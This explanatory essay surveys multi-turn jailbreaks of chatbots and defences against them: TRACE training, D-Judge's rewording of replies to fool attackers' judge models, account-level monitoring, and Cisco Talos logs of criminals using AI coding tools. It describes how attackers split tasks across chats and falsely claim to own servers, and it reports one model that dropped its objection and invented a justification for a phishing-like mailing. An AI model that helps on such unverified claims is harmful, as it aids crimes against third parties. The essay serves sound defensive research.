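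The tests also used fixed attack conversations, so the attacker could not respond to the trained model's replies. Crescendo's messages often worked less well when researchers reused them on another model, so an attacker who adapts might do better than these figures suggest.

### Whether the training needs conversations at all

In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model using only single requests. Each of the 400 requests had a safe answer and a harmful one. They then tested the model against seven attacks, five of which adapted to its replies.

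Their method gives more weight to the words in a safe answer that lead to a refusal. For each word j, it measures how much more likely the original model is to write that word than a copy with its refusal signal removed. Call this difference, on a logarithmic scale, rⱼ. The method then passes part of each word's credit back to the words before it:

Gⱼ = rⱼ + λGⱼ₊₁

Suppose the words "I cannot help" have differences of 0.2, 3.0 and 0.4, and λ is 0.5. The value for "help" stays at 0.4, "cannot" rises to 3.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 3.2, and "I" rises to 0.2 + 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.8. The first word now counts for much more because it leads to "cannot". The training also pushes the model away from selected parts of the harmful answer.

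On Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate of the seven attacks fell from 59.9% to 27.1%, and Crescendo's fell from 56.0% to 31.3%. With λ set to zero, so that no credit passed back, the average was 43.6%.

This is good evidence that multi-turn examples aren't necessary. But single-turn training doesn't reliably help, because five of the seven other training methods in the comparison left the same Llama model more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. X-Teaming also still succeeded 76.7% of the time against a Qwen model trained with TRACE.

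Li, Li and colleagues found a similar drawback for ordinary users. Wrongful refusals on Llama rose from 5.5% to 17.2%. A gentler setting lowered them to 12.2%, with an average attack success rate of 31.3%.

### Rewording replies to mislead an attacking program

Automated attackers usually rely on a judge model to tell them whether they are getting closer. After each reply, the judge gives a score, and the attacking program counts the turn as progress if

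sₜ > max(s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

An attack program rewrites its message and tries again if the judge's score for the last reply hasn't improved. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) interferes with these scores. A small language model rewords every reply so that it means the same but looks more harmful to a judge. A second model checks that the original and reworded replies imply each other, and triggers another rewording if they don't.

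Suppose a program is used to find out who stole the necklace, and its judge scores the chatbot's replies from 1 to 5. The chatbot reveals that two guests missed dinner, which should score a 2, but the rewording makes it sound so significant that the judge gives it a 4. The next reply reveals more but scores a 3, so the program abandons a line of questioning that was working. If a harmless reply scores a 5, the program may stop because the score indicates that it has identified the thief.

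Gong and colleagues tested five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o. They judged success from the chatbot's original reply when each attack ended, so the rewording couldn't distort the result.

| Defence | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Average of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 73.0% | 58.3% |
| Best per-message filter | 54.7% | 58.0% | 40.4% |
| Better of two conversation-level detectors | 75.5% | 64.8% | 50.2% |
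| D-Judge | 12.0% | 17.0% | 8.6% |

Part of D-Judge's effect comes from attack programs that stop once they get a top score. When X-Teaming continued past that point, its success rate against D-Judge rose from 17.0% to 30.8%. The effect also depends on which model the attacker uses as a judge. In another X-Teaming test, D-Judge cut the success rate from 51.6% to 6.4% when the attacker's judge was GPT-4o, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% when it was GPT-5.4.

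The method also works alongside safety training. On Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate was 45.6% without a defence, 17.0% with circuit breakers, 10.7% with D-Judge and 3.0% with both. Circuit breakers alone cut Crescendo's success rate from 61.0% to 18.9%, a far larger drop than Bullwinkel and colleagues measured. The two teams used different tasks, but that may not explain all of the difference.

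### What ordinary users and human attackers would notice

D-Judge doesn't try to recognise attackers, so it rewords the replies to all users. On a test of conversation quality, GPT-4's average score fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, and its writing score fell from 9.65 to 8.25. Gong and colleagues point out that a judge model also grades this test, so the rewording may mislead it as well. Scores barely changed on a test of following instructions, which doesn't use a judge model.

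The rewording also takes 5.4 milliseconds per token for each attempt, and replies in ordinary conversations need an average of 1.5 attempts. A 300-token reply would therefore arrive about 2.4 seconds later. The chatbot couldn't show its reply word by word, because the check on meaning needs the complete text.

More seriously, rewriting sometimes changes a reply's meaning. Gong and colleagues asked people to compare 100 rewritten replies with the originals. Among the rewrites that the automatic check accepted, people agreed in 90% of cases that the two versions gave the same amount of usable information. In one published example, a description of how some people pirate copyrighted material became an instruction to do it, and the check accepted the two as equivalent. The rewriter is also instructed to remove warnings and words such as "might", which someone asking about a medicine may need.

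Gong and colleagues tested no human attackers, and there is little reason to expect the same protection against them. A person who wants to know who stole the necklace can read the reply and see whether it names the thief. An alarming tone might briefly mislead someone who doesn't know the subject, but the reply still contains the information. Gong and colleagues doubt that D-Judge would stop messages an attacker had prepared on another model, because that attacker no longer needs the scores.

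### Five questions in five conversations

None of this lets a conversation-level filter connect one chat with another, so a task divided among several chats can still get through. Li and colleagues tested only attacks within a single conversation, so their survey doesn't show how often splitting a task across chats succeeds.

Suppose the reader of the detective novel opens a new chat for each of the five questions. A filter that keeps a running sum would start each chat at zero. With the same scores as before, the five sums would be 0.00, 0.81, 1.35, 1.58 and 1.79, all below the alarm level of 5. A monitor that linked the chats would reach 5.53 and stop the user at the fifth question.

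Splitting makes the user's work harder, though. "Those two" means nothing in a new chat, so the user has to name the colonel and the pianist and mention the necklace, which gives even a per-message filter more information to judge by.

The obvious way to link conversations is by account, which lets the operator check related requests together, count refusals across chats and suspend an account that has had too many refusals.

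Suppose each attempt succeeds 2% of the time, and the operator suspends an account after 20 failures. The chance of success before suspension is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

so an attacker would need about three accounts on average. If a new account is free and takes a minute to open, suspension achieves very little. It achieves more if each one requires a different phone number or payment card, but so does the inconvenience to everyone else.

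Refusals are also weak evidence of bad intentions. At the 0.05% refusal rate in Anthropic's trial, an ordinary user would receive 20 refusals in about 40,000 queries. A toxicologist whose questions the system refuses 5% of the time would reach 20 in about 400 queries. An office of 1,000 people sharing an account would also reach 20 if each person sent 40 ordinary queries. It would be safer to treat a run of refusals as a reason for a closer look than as grounds for automatic suspension.

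That closer look reduces users' privacy. Someone may ask a chatbot about an illness on Monday and a divorce on Thursday without wanting anyone to read the two together. The operator could keep only risk scores and delete the text, but then it couldn't tell whether five questions concern the same novel. Keeping short summaries for a few weeks would be a compromise, although a patient attacker could wait until they expire.

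An attacker can also split the task among chatbots from several companies, so that each company sees only its own part. The companies could pool their records, but then all of them might see what a user asked any one chatbot.

A monitor could instead group similar requests across all accounts. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that this stops existing automated attacks but not attackers who adapt to it.

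### What real attackers typed

Most of the evidence on multi-turn jailbreaks comes from researchers who attack models to test them. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, draws on records from people who were apparently committing crimes. The records include prompt logs from computers running AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, along with standing instructions and the resulting software. The attackers had exposed the material online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

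Cisco Talos found that one of the most common methods was to claim to own the equipment under attack, and in many cases the model accepted this without proof. Other attackers said they were taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay for reports of security flaws. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

In one case, the operator of a bulk email system wanted to email millions of people about changes to their accounts. The model objected that the recipients had no such accounts and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator replied that the recipients were former users of his own service. The model then withdrew its objection and invented a reason why the lists carried other companies' names.

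Some attackers split their tasks across sessions and files. The Talos researchers describe this as effective but don't count the cases, so it's unclear how common it was. The clearest case is Hephaestus, a set of tools from one of the more capable groups. It divided break-ins among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the whole plan, and the researchers found almost no sign that the models resisted. This fits the concern about filters that judge each request separately.

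Models sometimes objected, but occasionally too late. One user got help with software for flooding websites with traffic, and the model began to object only after delivering a working version. Another attacker was refused and switched to a model without safeguards. No account record at the first company could have prevented that switch.

Axios reported that some attackers also appeared to be using companies' compromised AI accounts. In those cases, an account-level monitor would mix the attacker's requests with those of employees, and suspending the account would cut off the employees too.

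The logs suggest that elaborate multi-turn methods matter less in everyday cybercrime than their share of the research literature implies. Someone who can get help by writing "this is my server" has no reason to plan a Crescendo conversation. Training a model against every published multi-turn attack would not stop people from getting help with that simple claim.

This may not apply to all misuse. Talos could study only attackers who had been careless with their files, and others may use more careful methods. Cybersecurity is also unusual because professionals have legitimate reasons to make many of the same requests, as Nick Biasini of Talos pointed out to Axios. A model that refused them all would be useless for testing a company's defences. Plain claims seem to work less well on the weapons questions that Anthropic's filter covers, since experienced red-teamers needed many hours to find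 a way past it, so attackers have more use for elaborate methods there.

Reading more of the conversation doesn't help much with spotting a false claim of permission, because the evidence that would settle it is outside the conversation. An operator can ask for that evidence before giving access, as Anthropic does when it requires organisations to apply for Mythos, and someone who really owns a server can usually provide it.
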